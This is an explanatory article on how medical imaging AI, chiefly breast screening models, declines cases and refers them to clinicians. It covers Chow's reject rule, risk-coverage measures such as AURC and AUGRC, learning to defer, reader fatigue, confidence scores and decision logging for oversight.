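# Abstention and decision logging in medical imaging AI: when a model should decline a case, and how records of its decisions support oversight

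## How an imaging model declines a case and what is recorded

In medical imaging AI, abstention means that a model gives no answer on a case. Most models that read mammograms, chest X-rays or smear slides return a result for every image they receive, right or wrong. A model that can abstain declines some cases and refers them to a clinician, who decides them instead. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, traces the idea to work published in 1970, before modern neural networks. It describes such a system as two functions, a predictor that produces an answer and a rejector that determines whether the system outputs that answer or an empty symbol.

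A model can also abstain on part of a case. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave hospital doctors a model's scores for three possible causes of respiratory failure: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When a score was likely to mislead, some of the doctors saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of that score, but still saw the scores for the other diagnoses.

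Breast screening gives the clearest example of how a model declines a case and what is recorded, because programmes examine very large numbers of mostly healthy women, follow a fixed routine, and learn within a few years which women had cancer.

### One mammogram from scanner to report

At a breast screening, a radiographer takes four X-ray images, one from above and one at an angle for each breast. Without AI, two radiologists then read the images independently, which is called double reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Germany, if either reader finds a case suspicious, it goes to a consensus conference with a head radiologist. If the case still looks suspicious after the conference, the programme invites the woman back for ultrasound, extra views or other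 tests. The recall rate is the share of screened women who are invited back. It was 41.9 per 1,000 among the 461,818 women in the German study, and about one in seven of the recalled women had cancer.

AI adds several steps between the scanner and the readers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scottish service that first checked that each examination had exactly one image of each of the four standard views. Only examinations that passed went to the vendor's server, with the woman's identity removed. The vendor's software, Mia, gave each woman a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for images that looked more like cancer, and recommended recall if the score was above a threshold.

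A deployed system's operating point is the threshold, or set of thresholds, at which it acts. Mia's vendor supplies six operating points. At the one in live use, the software flagged 1,345 examinations that the human readers had cleared, and a second look at those examinations led to 11 cancer diagnoses. A stricter setting would have flagged 896 and caught 10 of the 11 cancers. Whether the 449 additional reviews are justified by one more diagnosis depends on the resources a review takes and the harm a late diagnosis causes.

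An operating point can also drift from its intended setting. The vendor had recommended recalibrating Mia before the Scottish study, but time and governance rules did not allow it, so the team used thresholds from older data at the same site. The software then recommended recall for 14.6% of women, against 13.0% in the older data. Google's mammography system had a similar problem at 12 British sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the incoming cases there differed enough from the earlier ones (a distribution shift) that the thresholds needed resetting.

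Routing then uses the model's output to determine who reads the case and how many times. In Scotland, two people read every mammogram regardless of the output, and the software could only add a further reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Swedish MASAI trial, the software helped determine whether one or two radiologists would read a mammogram. This is routing without abstention, because the model has given its answer and a radiologist reads the mammogram either way. Other systems let some mammograms through without a human reader. Any radiologist's report goes into the patient's file, and the software should leave its own entry whatever the route.

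### How screening programmes count errors

If 80 of 10,000 women have breast cancer, the prevalence is 8 per 1,000. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* reports that more than 99% of screening mammograms are cancer-free, which is why people consider sparing radiologists the clearly normal ones.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall. In the AI group of the Swedish trial, sensitivity was 80.5% and specificity was 98.5%. At these rates, screening the 10,000 women would find about 64 of the 80 cancers, miss about 16, and recall about 149 women without cancer. The recall rate, which includes the women whose cancers are found, would be 2.1%. Missed cancers diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one, are called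 interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues counted 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 under ordinary double reading, a difference that could be due to chance.

Rare disease makes plain accuracy nearly useless here. A program that labelled all 10,000 mammograms normal would be right 99.2% of the time.

All these figures depend on a reference standard, the best available evidence of whether each woman had cancer. This can be a biopsy for a woman who is recalled, but for a woman sent home it is whether cancer is found during follow-up, so the length of follow-up affects the results. In the study of Google's system, which followed women for 39 months, the first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7%. In the Swedish trial, which followed women for two years, ordinary double reading had a sensitivity of 73.8%. Part of the difference comes from comparing one reader with two. Longer follow-up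 also lowers measured sensitivity because it counts cancers that surfaced years after the mammogram, including some that no reader could have seen on it.

A model that can decline cases is also measured by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 cases in 100 and declines the 20 about which it is least confident, giving a coverage of 80%. If eight of the ten errors are among the declined cases, two remain among the 80 answers, and selective risk falls to 2.5%. If only two are among the declined cases, eight remain, and selective risk is still 10%, so the 20 referrals have not reduced the error rate on the rest. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) makes this point when it notes that two models with identical accuracy "can behave very differently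 under referral". The difference comes from the confidence score, the number used to rank cases by how likely the model is to be right.

Konuk, Welch and colleagues point out in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* that selective risk leaves out the mistakes made by whoever decides the declined cases. If a clinician errs on four of the 20 referrals, the total is six errors in 100, fewer than the model's ten. If the clinician errs on nine, the total is eleven, and referral has made things worse. A model could also look best on selective risk alone by answering almost nothing. Konuk and colleagues therefore count every error over all the cases, whoever made it.

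### Three practices under one name

Writers use "abstention", "selective prediction" and "selective classification" for at least three different practices.

One way to decline a case is to reject the image before the model scores it. Under the Scottish rule of one image per mammographic view, a woman with a fifth image gets no score, however normal her breasts look and regardless of how confident the model would be. Hendrickx and colleagues call this design a separate rejector, a filter that decides whether the predictor receives the case. It suits inputs that are damaged, out of scope or unlike the training data, but it can also exclude many cases. In Scotland, the software's exclusion criteria ruled out 1,260 women, 10.4% of those whose images were available to it.

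A model can also decline a case because its prediction is uncertain. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a system of this type, built by Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. Their model produces a score for the probability of cancer and an estimate of how uncertain that score is. When the uncertainty is low, the score alone determines whether the woman is recalled. When it is high, two radiologists read the case. The team tested this rule on old examinations, so it didn't affect anyone's care. The model would have decided 38% of cases and referred the rest. One 67-year-old woman scored 40, below the threshold for recall, but the uncertainty was 0.86, high enough for the rule to refer her to the radiologists. She had an invasive cancer, which both radiologists had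 flagged.

The remaining practice is to answer only the cases with the lowest risk scores. In a trial of 31,301 women, whose abstract is on the French site cancer.fr, examinations that the software rated low risk counted as normal in the AI arm, and radiologists double read all the others. Reading work fell by 63.6%. Using such a rule in a live service, with no clinician reading the cleared cases, is autonomous triage. The system may only answer "normal", so a mammogram with an obvious tumour and a score of 0.98 goes to the radiologists even though the model's confidence is very high. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, work on dismissing clearly negative mammograms and list this under "selective classification", a term others also use for declining cases because of uncertainty.

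Four invented cases show where the rules part company.

| Case | Image check | Decline when uncertain | Answer only the lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five images, breasts look normal | Rejected | Not reached | Not reached |
| Obvious tumour, high score, low uncertainty | Passes | Answered: recall | Referred |
| Low score, high uncertainty | Passes | Referred | Answered: normal |
| Low score, low uncertainty | Passes | Answered: normal | Answered: normal |

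The low score with high uncertainty is the dangerous one. A rule that looks only at the risk score clears that woman without hesitation.

### A low score is not the same as a safe one

Many systems use a single score both to make a prediction and to estimate its certainty, treating scores farther from the middle of the scale as more certain. Vara, the software in the German study, tags an examination "normal" when its score is very low and raises an alert, the "safety net", when its score is very high. It offers no prediction for scores in between. It tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and triggered the safety net for 1.5%, so its coverage was about 58%.

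That often works, but it fails in both directions. If a type of calcification proves malignant in three women out of ten, a score of 0.3 is right, and training on more examples would not change it, because the images do not contain the missing information. The score is middling but reliable. (Calibration measures whether cases scored 0.3 prove malignant three times in ten.) Deciding whether to recall a woman with this calcification is still hard because her case is uncertain, even though the score describes it correctly.

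A low score, such as 0.02, can mislead when the image comes from an unfamiliar source, because it may reflect the image processing as much as the breast. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial algorithm on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine and found that its performance differed considerably between them. Performance can differ even when the manufacturer is the same. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) warn that software trained on one set of processed images may do less well when the acquisition or processing settings differ.

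A separate uncertainty estimate does not prevent every missed cancer either. In the Dutch data, a 52-year-old woman scored 30 with an uncertainty of 0.57, which the system counted as certain, so it would not have recalled her. She had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The first radiologist had also cleared her, and she was recalled only after a second reading and arbitration. Hers was the only cancer found at screening that the rule would have missed in this way, so the estimate usually worked, but it depended on a threshold for "certain" that someone had chosen.

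### Access logs and decision records

Hospitals already log who accesses patient data. DICOM, the standard for storing and exchanging medical images, includes a format for these logs. An audit entry under DICOM (2026) records who accessed the data, when, from where, what action they took, and which patient's records were involved. These entries are kept for security, so that an administrator can find out whether someone looked at a file without good reason.

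An audit log entry could show that a piece of software opened a mammogram at 10:42 and that the operation succeeded. It is not meant to record the score, the threshold or why the case went to two readers or to none. Those belong in a decision record, which stores the input, model version, output or refusal, routing and, later, the outcome for one use of the model. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI* that the audit logs of electronic health records also do not capture the use of AI models, and propose a common format, MedLog, to fill the gap. The software opens a MedLog record when the model starts to run, so a failed run is still recorded. Staff or other systems can add the diagnosis months later.

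The distinction matters most when a case has no AI result, because the remedy depends on the reason. In the Scottish study, images from 4,992 women never reached the software because an old coding error ended the mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Another 1,260 women fell under the exclusion criteria. With a model like the Dutch one, a third group would have had scores too uncertain to use. The first group needs a software repair, the second a wider approved scope, and the third a better model or more radiologists, but the clinical file would show only two radiologists' readings and no AI result for all of them. MedLog would capture only some of these cases because it creates one record per model run. A service would find the images that were never sent only by comparing the log with its list of attendances.

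The same scan can also get a different score from one year to the next as the software changes, so a stored score is hard to interpret without a version number. Vara had ten software updates during the German study, three of them with new models. In Norway, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version of one product gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version.

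### Coverage, errors and accountability

A service that lets a model decline cases must balance reading time, errors and accountability. Higher coverage, meaning that the model answers a larger share of cases, saves reading time but usually leads to more errors among the answers, because they include cases that are harder for the model. No clinician forms a view on the cases the model settles alone, which affects whether anyone can later establish how a decision was made and who is accountable for it.

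In the German group where radiologists used the software, it tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. The radiologists still read these examinations and found 20 cancers, or about one in 7,700. To find them, they sent 8,032 of the examinations to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 women, nearly all of whom had no cancer. If nobody had read the tagged examinations, about 1,900 women would have avoided a recall, but the programme would have missed 20 cancers at that visit.

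The programme would not have known about the 20 missed cancers at the time. Some would presumably have surfaced later as interval cancers, others at the next screening. When a radiologist misses a cancer, the programme can check the report and talk to the radiologist. If software cleared the examination alone, investigators have only the images and whatever the system stored about its decision. If it stored only that a file was opened, they cannot tell whether the model misread the mammogram or someone had set the threshold too high.

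## When declining costs less than answering

A model should decline a case when the expected loss from its best answer is greater than the expected loss from asking a clinician. Chi-Keung Chow expressed this idea as a formula in 1970, and most later rules for abstention are variations on it.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a model estimates from a mammogram the probability p that a woman has cancer. The system can clear her, flag her for recall, or refer the mammogram to a radiologist. Clearing her is a mistake only if she has cancer, so its expected loss is p times the loss from a miss. The expected loss from flagging her is (1 − p) times the loss from a false alarm. The loss from a referral is the same for every p. Chow's rule chooses the option with the lowest expected loss.

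Suppose a miss carries a penalty of 500, a false alarm 10 and a referral 1. These figures are invented, and only their ratios matter. If p is the probability that a case is positive, clearing it has an expected penalty of 500p, which is lower than the penalty for referral when p is below 0.002. Flagging it has an expected penalty of 10(1 − p), which is lower than the penalty for referral when p is above 0.9. The model refers every case in between to the radiologist.

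That range is wide, but reasonable given how rare cancer is at screening. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, the average woman has a p of 0.008, so the expected cost is 4 for clearing her and 9.92 for flagging her, compared with 1 for a referral. The model can clear a woman without a reader only if it puts her risk at no more than a quarter of the average. A good model may do that for most healthy women, but its ability to do so has to be demonstrated.

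There isn't always a referral zone. As p rises, the cost of clearing rises and the cost of flagging falls. They are equal at p = 10/510, or about 0.02, where each is 9.8. At any other p, one of the two costs less than 9.8. If a referral costs more than 9.8, the system should therefore answer every case, flagging above 0.02 and clearing below. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the general limit as the cost of a miss times the cost of a false alarm, divided by their sum. When both errors cost 1, as in Chow's original version, the limit is 0.5.

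*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule requires knowing only which side of each threshold a probability falls on. If a referral costs 0.2 and either error costs 1, the system flags any case above 0.8, whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Accuracy therefore matters only near the thresholds. In screening, one threshold is 0.002, where a small absolute error is a large relative one. If women with a stated risk of 0.001 really have a risk of 0.004, clearing each of them has an expected cost of 2, twice that of a referral. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

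*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a medical version of the rule for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. The doctor withholds treatment when the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, treats when it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and tests when it is in between. Both thresholds depend on how reliable the test is. Chow's fixed referral cost does not account for the radiologist's reliability, an omission that causes problems later.

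The referral cost is also hard to set, because hospitals measure a missed cancer in harm to a patient and a referral in minutes of a radiologist's time, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, studied two approaches that don't require setting this cost directly. A service can set a maximum selective risk and answer as many cases as possible within it, or set a minimum coverage and make selective risk as low as possible. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which declines a case when the expected cost of the best answer exceeds a threshold. A manager who decides that radiologists can take 30% of the mammograms has therefore implicitly set a referral cost.

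### Risk-coverage curves

A threshold gives one coverage and one selective risk. To compare models across all thresholds, researchers draw a risk-coverage curve. They sort the cases from most to least confident, add them one at a time, and plot the error rate among the cases included so far. At full coverage, the curve reaches the model's ordinary error rate. With a good confidence score, the curve stays low until late because the errors are added last, while with a useless score it is roughly flat.

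The area under this curve, AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverages, and lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the selective risk expected when the coverage is chosen at random. A model gets a low AURC by making few errors and by having those errors fall among its least confident answers. AURC is still a main measure in medical imaging. In *DEGRE*, Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) report that their method for deciding when to decline cut AURC by an average of 68.2% across twelve sets of MRI, X-ray and CT images, compared with a standard ensemble of models.

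*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) criticizes AURC for giving far too much weight to a few confident errors. Suppose two models each read ten cases and get two wrong. Model A's errors rank first and tenth in confidence, and Model B's rank fourth and fifth. Across the 16 possible pairs of an error and a correct answer, Model A ranks the correct answer higher in 8 and Model B in only 6, so Model A has the better ranking. Yet Model A's AURC is worse, at 0.30 against 0.19 for Model B, because the error at the top of its list makes selective risk 100% when coverage is one case, 50% when it is two, 33% when it is three, and so on.

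Their alternative, generalised risk, divides the errors among answered cases by all the cases, including the declined ones. For the earlier model that made two errors in 80 answers and declined 20 cases, it is 2% instead of 2.5%. Averaging generalised risk over all coverages gives the AUGRC, which is 0.11 for Model A and 0.13 for Model B, the right way round. For a large set of cases it has a simple formula. Let a be the model's accuracy and q the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one:

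AUGRC = (1 − q) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

A model with 95% accuracy and random confidence scores has q = 0.5 and an AUGRC of 2.5%. Perfect ranking would lower the AUGRC to 0.125%.

The choice of measure changes which methods look best. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. In one test on everyday photographs, a few confident errors out of 446 reversed the order of two methods. The photographs behind those errors were mostly ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC was partly measuring mistakes in the reference standard. Screening data, which rely on follow-up, have the same weakness. One could still defend AURC, since no sensible threshold will catch a confident error.

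AUGRC also has a weakness. A model that declines cases at random lowers its generalised risk just by answering fewer of them, and the risk falls to zero at zero coverage. Both measures also average over coverages that no hospital would use. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the area to a relevant range, and Konuk and colleagues similarly use ranges that start at 50%, 75% or 90% coverage. Both measures also count a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each, unless researchers weight them differently.

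### Ten thousand mammograms

Counting all errors equally can make abstention look much better than it is. Suppose a model reads 10,000 screening exams, 80 of them from women with cancer. It misses 12 cancers and raises 500 false alarms. Its developers then let it decline the 3,000 exams it is least confident about. These include 400 of the false alarms and 30 of the cancers it had detected, but none of the 12 it had missed.

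| | All 10,000 exams | 7,000 answered | 3,000 declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Cancers the model detects | 68 | 38 | 30 |
| Cancers the model misses | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| False alarms | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Error rate | 5.1% | 1.6% | 13.3% |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 76% | 100% |
| Specificity | 95.0% | 98.6% | 86.5% |

(The last column shows what the model would have answered.)

Referring the model's doubtful cases cuts its error rate by more than two thirds but catches none of the 12 missed cancers, because the model cleared those women confidently. A developer could still truthfully advertise the lower error rate. Nearly all the improvement comes from fewer false alarms, which are so much more common than misses that they make up most of the errors. A "normal" result is now slightly less reassuring, since one cleared woman in 572 has cancer, compared with one in 786 when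 the model answered every case.

The fall in sensitivity from 85% to 76% can also be misleading. It reflects 30 cancers that the model would have caught but now refers to radiologists. The model is no worse at finding cancer in any given mammogram. Whether the referrals do harm depends on whether the radiologists also catch those cancers.

Similar patterns appear in real data, though the closest examples come from outside imaging. In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025), a model that could decline individual diagnoses became steadily more accurate as it declined more. Its F1 score, which rewards finding true cases without false alarms and ignores correctly identified negatives, rose when it declined 10% but then fell sharply because the shared threshold discarded too many true positives. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*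 (2026) reports that, across 25 clinical conditions, declining low-confidence cases helped least, and sometimes hurt, where the model's probabilities for the rarer class were poor.

A report on abstention should give the model's coverage, along with its sensitivity, specificity, and counts of missed cancers and false alarms on the cases it answered. It should give the same figures for the declined cases, so that readers can see which errors the referrals removed and which correct answers they gave up. It should also give the misses and false alarms for the whole service after clinicians have decided the referred cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) adds a reason to break these figures down by patient group: a model may decline some groups much more often than others, and an institution could use "uncertainty" as a pretext for turning away people it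 would rather not serve.

*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) describes a model that declined 18 of 1,000 brain images. Its answers would have been wrong for 12 of them and right for six. Declining these images reduced selective risk, the error rate among answered cases, from 3.40% to 2.24%, leaving 22 errors. Alshamlan argues that papers should report coverage, selective risk, the share of errors caught and the error rate among declined cases together. No radiologist read the 18 images, so the study has no error rate for the model and a radiologist combined. Alshamlan also could not draw a risk-coverage curve, because nobody had kept the model's probabilities for each image.

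### Learning where the clinician errs

If the 3,000 declined mammograms go to a radiologist who misses one cancer in five and recalls 1.5% of healthy women, the radiologist will miss six of the 30 cancers among them. The service then misses 18 cancers, compared with 12 for the model alone, while false alarms fall from 500 to about 145. At the costs used earlier, the total is 13,450, compared with 11,000 for the model alone and 10,000 with referral to a perfect reader. Abstention therefore makes the service worse, even though it lowers the total error rate from 5.1% to 1.6%.

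The cost of a referral is the reader's time plus the expected cost of the reader's own mistakes, which grows with p, so Chow's rule is wrong to treat it as fixed. Adding this radiologist's errors to the rule raises the clearing threshold slightly, from 0.002 to about 0.003, and lowers the flagging threshold from 0.9 to about 0.08. Above that level, the woman is likely enough to have cancer that recalling her directly has a lower expected cost than referring her to a reader who might dismiss her.

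Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the name "learning to defer" for systems that take the clinician's errors into account. During training, each referral incurs the loss from the clinician's actual decision on that case, whereas older methods assign every referral the same loss. Madras and colleagues prove that the older methods are a special case, in which the clinician does equally well on everything. Their example is a model that performs badly on amelanocytic melanoma, a skin cancer without the usual dark pigment. Ordinary abstention would refer these cases, but if the clinician is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty and refer the cases that clinicians are good at.

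*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) states that, when all errors are equally harmful, a model should refer a case if the clinician is at least as likely to be right as the model. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about one X-ray and a radiologist has a 55% chance. On another X-ray, the model has a 90% chance and the radiologist 97%. The model should refer only the second X-ray, even though it is more likely to be wrong about the first.

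To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of possible answers. The correct diagnosis always earns credit in training, while deferring earns credit only if the expert was right on that case. This can work better than training a model first and comparing its confidence with the expert's afterwards. In their illustration, a simple model cannot do well on both of two patient groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. Training the model alone produces a poor compromise between the groups, but training it with the deferral rule allows it to concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

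All this requires records of what clinicians decided on the same images, and few public datasets have them. Most researchers simulate the clinician instead. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real readings of 324 chest X-rays, each read by up to ten radiologists, with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of findings and the radiologists on 91.9%, or 92.3% with assistance. Classic learning to defer, which chose between the AI and an unassisted radiologist, also reached 92.0%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the dataset was too small for it to learn a useful rule. A version that could also defer to a radiologist who sees the AI's output reached 97.5% while deferring 38.2% of cases.

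That is a large gain, but there are reasons for caution. No radiologist had read every image, so the team pooled the readings into one composite reader, which blurs the differences between individuals that a deferral rule is meant to use. A rule given only the finding in question, and nothing from the image, also did as well as any other. Its gain apparently came from one kind of reader being better at, say, enlarged hearts and another at fractures. That could be useful to a hospital, but it falls well short of identifying the particular X-ray a doctor will misread. The gain was also measured in accuracy, so it may not mean fewer missed diseases.

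Konuk and colleagues had better data on individual cases. About 14 doctors had assessed each ovarian ultrasound exam, and tissue diagnosis was the reference standard. Doctors also made more errors on the exams the model was unsure about, but their error rate rose more slowly than the model's. Referring exams to doctors therefore helped when the model's confidence was below a certain level, but referring more exams than that made the combined results worse. The best number of referrals depended heavily on how confidence was estimated. One method did best when the model answered 60% of cases, and another when it answered 95%.

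### Limited and tired readers

Radiologists may not have time for every case that a rule would refer. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) treats this as a separate problem, in which the limit is how fast people can process the declined cases. The equivalence that Franc and colleagues proved means the service can handle a shortage by raising the penalty for referral until radiologists can keep up with the declined cases. In the original example, a penalty of 5 instead of 1 would shrink the referral zone to cancer probabilities between 0.01 and 0.5. A staffing shortage could therefore lead the system to clear women with up to a 1% chance of cancer, five times the previous limit, without anyone deciding that this risk is acceptable.

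When referral places are scarce, they should go to the cases where even the model's better answer has a high expected cost. If a miss costs 500 and a false alarm costs 10, the most valuable referral is a woman with about a 2% chance of disease, for whom either answer has an expected cost of about 9.8. Flagging a woman with a 50% chance has an expected cost of only 5, and recall is clearly the right decision for her, although her diagnosis is far more uncertain. A system that ranks cases by how close they are to 50% would therefore refer the wrong women. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) offers an option for services that cannot agree on costs, which is to set separate limits on the share of diseased and of healthy cases that the model may decline.

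Capacity also affects the quality of the readings. Learning-to-defer methods usually assume that a clinician's error rate on a given kind of case stays the same however many cases they have already read. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite the case of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the typical 50. If fatigue raised the miss rate of the radiologist in our example from 20% to 30%, the top of the referral zone would fall from about 0.08 to 0.055, and a rule set for the lower miss rate would be slightly wrong by the end of the day.

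Their system, FALCON, keeps a running count of the cases it has referred and uses it in each new decision. The simulated expert improves during a short warm-up and then tires. In one version, its accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. Every referral adds to the expert's workload, so sending a moderately hard case now makes a later referral less valuable. The designers also keep the expert's share of cases within a set range, which is 55% to 65% for a coverage of about 40%. FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage, including with simulated experts whose fatigue patterns were not used in training.

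This is good evidence that a rule that ignores fatigue loses accuracy when fatigue exists. The evidence about radiologists is weaker, because the experts' fatigue followed the designers' curve exactly, with no recovery until the next session. At any given workload, the experts were also equally likely to err on every image, whereas the doctors in the ultrasound study did worse on the hard ones. A service that refers only difficult cases could therefore tire its readers faster than the number of cases suggests. Clinicians may also read differently when they know that a model has declined a case, and none of these formulas accounts for that.

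## Confidence scores and calibration

Chow's rule needs a probability for each case, and a risk-coverage curve needs a ranking of cases. The probability and the ranking both come from a confidence score, which developers can compute in several ways from the same network. The score they choose affects which errors a service can catch by referral, but some errors will be missed whichever score they use.

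### From image to score

A classification network outputs one raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If a mammogram has a logit of 2 for "normal" and 0 for "cancer", the exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The simplest confidence score is the highest probability, here 0.88, known as the top class probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used it as a benchmark for other scores, but warned that it is misleading when read on its own.

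Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of just the largest:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability. With two answers, its maximum is 1, when each has a probability of 0.5. For a two-answer model, entropy ranks cases by uncertainty exactly as the top class probability does, because both depend only on how far the probabilities are from 0.5. With more answers, the rankings can differ. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an entropy of 1, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.5, although the top class probability is the same.

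Both scores can flag an image that falls between the classes the network has learned, but neither can flag one that the network misreads with high confidence.

Developers can also estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, by training the same network several times from different random starting points and comparing the results. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) splits an ensemble's total uncertainty, the entropy of its members' averaged prediction, into two parts. The average of the members' own entropies measures the ambiguity they share, and the remainder measures their disagreement. If five members all give a cancer probability of 0.5, the total entropy is 1 and the disagreement is 0. If they give 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the total is still 1, but the members' own entropies average only 0.58, so the disagreement is 0.42.

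Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, and the Monte Carlo version keeps doing so when the network is in use. The software runs the same image through the network many times and measures how much the answers vary. Jebeli and colleagues used 50 runs. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports diminishing returns beyond 20 to 30, and notes that the quality of the uncertainty estimate depends on where the dropout layers are. Every run uses the same trained network with some units switched off, so a mistake the whole network has learned will tend to appear in all of them. A related method, test-time augmentation, keeps the network unchanged and varies the image, for example by flipping it or changing its contrast.

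The remaining approach measures distance from the training data. Just before its final layer, a network represents each image as a list of numbers, its features. Developers calculate the average features μ of each class in the training data, and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image with features f is then

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

for the nearest class. A departure from the average counts for more in directions where training images vary little. This score can flag an image from an unfamiliar machine even when the predicted probability is extreme, but an ambiguous image of a familiar kind will look unremarkable.

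Distance-based detection also fails when the network has not learned the features that distinguish a new image from the familiar classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats because training had not required the network to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes barely better than chance.

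Four invented mammograms show what each score can catch. The top class probability and entropy are for the average of five ensemble members.

| Mammogram | Members' cancer probabilities | Top class probability | Entropy | Disagreement | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous calcification, familiar machine | 0.5 from all five | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | Short |
| Rare lesion that the members learned differently | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.42 | Short |
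| Cancer, unfamiliar machine | 0.02 from all five | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0 | Long |
| Cancer that resembles normal tissue, familiar machine | 0.02 from all five | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0 | Short |

The scores cannot flag the last cancer, because a healthy woman's mammogram could have exactly the same ones. A service could refer this cancer only by referring many healthy women too. The 12 missed cancers in the earlier example of 10,000 mammograms were of this kind. Adding ensemble members may not help, as Khan and Ahmad (2026) point out in *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*. Skin photographs often contain hairs, ruler marks and gel bubbles that happen to occur with certain diagnoses, and members trained on the same photographs may all learn the same shortcut. They then agree with each other even when they are wrong.

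### No score is best everywhere

Large comparisons have repeatedly found that elaborate confidence scores have no dependable advantage over simple ones. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a simple softmax score did best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that no advanced score consistently beat it across medical datasets.

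The newer study by Jebeli and colleagues covers more than 242,000 retinal photographs, three eye diseases and three versions of a modern network. For age-related macular degeneration, one network could answer only 4.7% of cases at a 5% error rate when it used the top class probability as its confidence score, but 57.3% with test-time augmentation. For diabetic retinopathy, test-time augmentation made that network's ranking of cases worse, and no combination of network and score could answer more than 6% of cases at the same error rate.

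The spread of an ensemble's predictions ranked errors less well than the top class probability in all nine combinations of disease and network. This is limited evidence against ensembles, because the members shared everything except their final layer and their predictions could therefore differ little. Spread alone also gives the best possible score to the first mammogram in the table, even though all five members give it the same uncertain prediction. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ensembles of five separately trained networks improved the ranking more than any other method tested on everyday photographs. The gain can be small, however. When Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) ranked images of the gut in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, average accuracy across all coverages was 78.6% using ensemble entropy and 77.9% using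 a single network's confidence.

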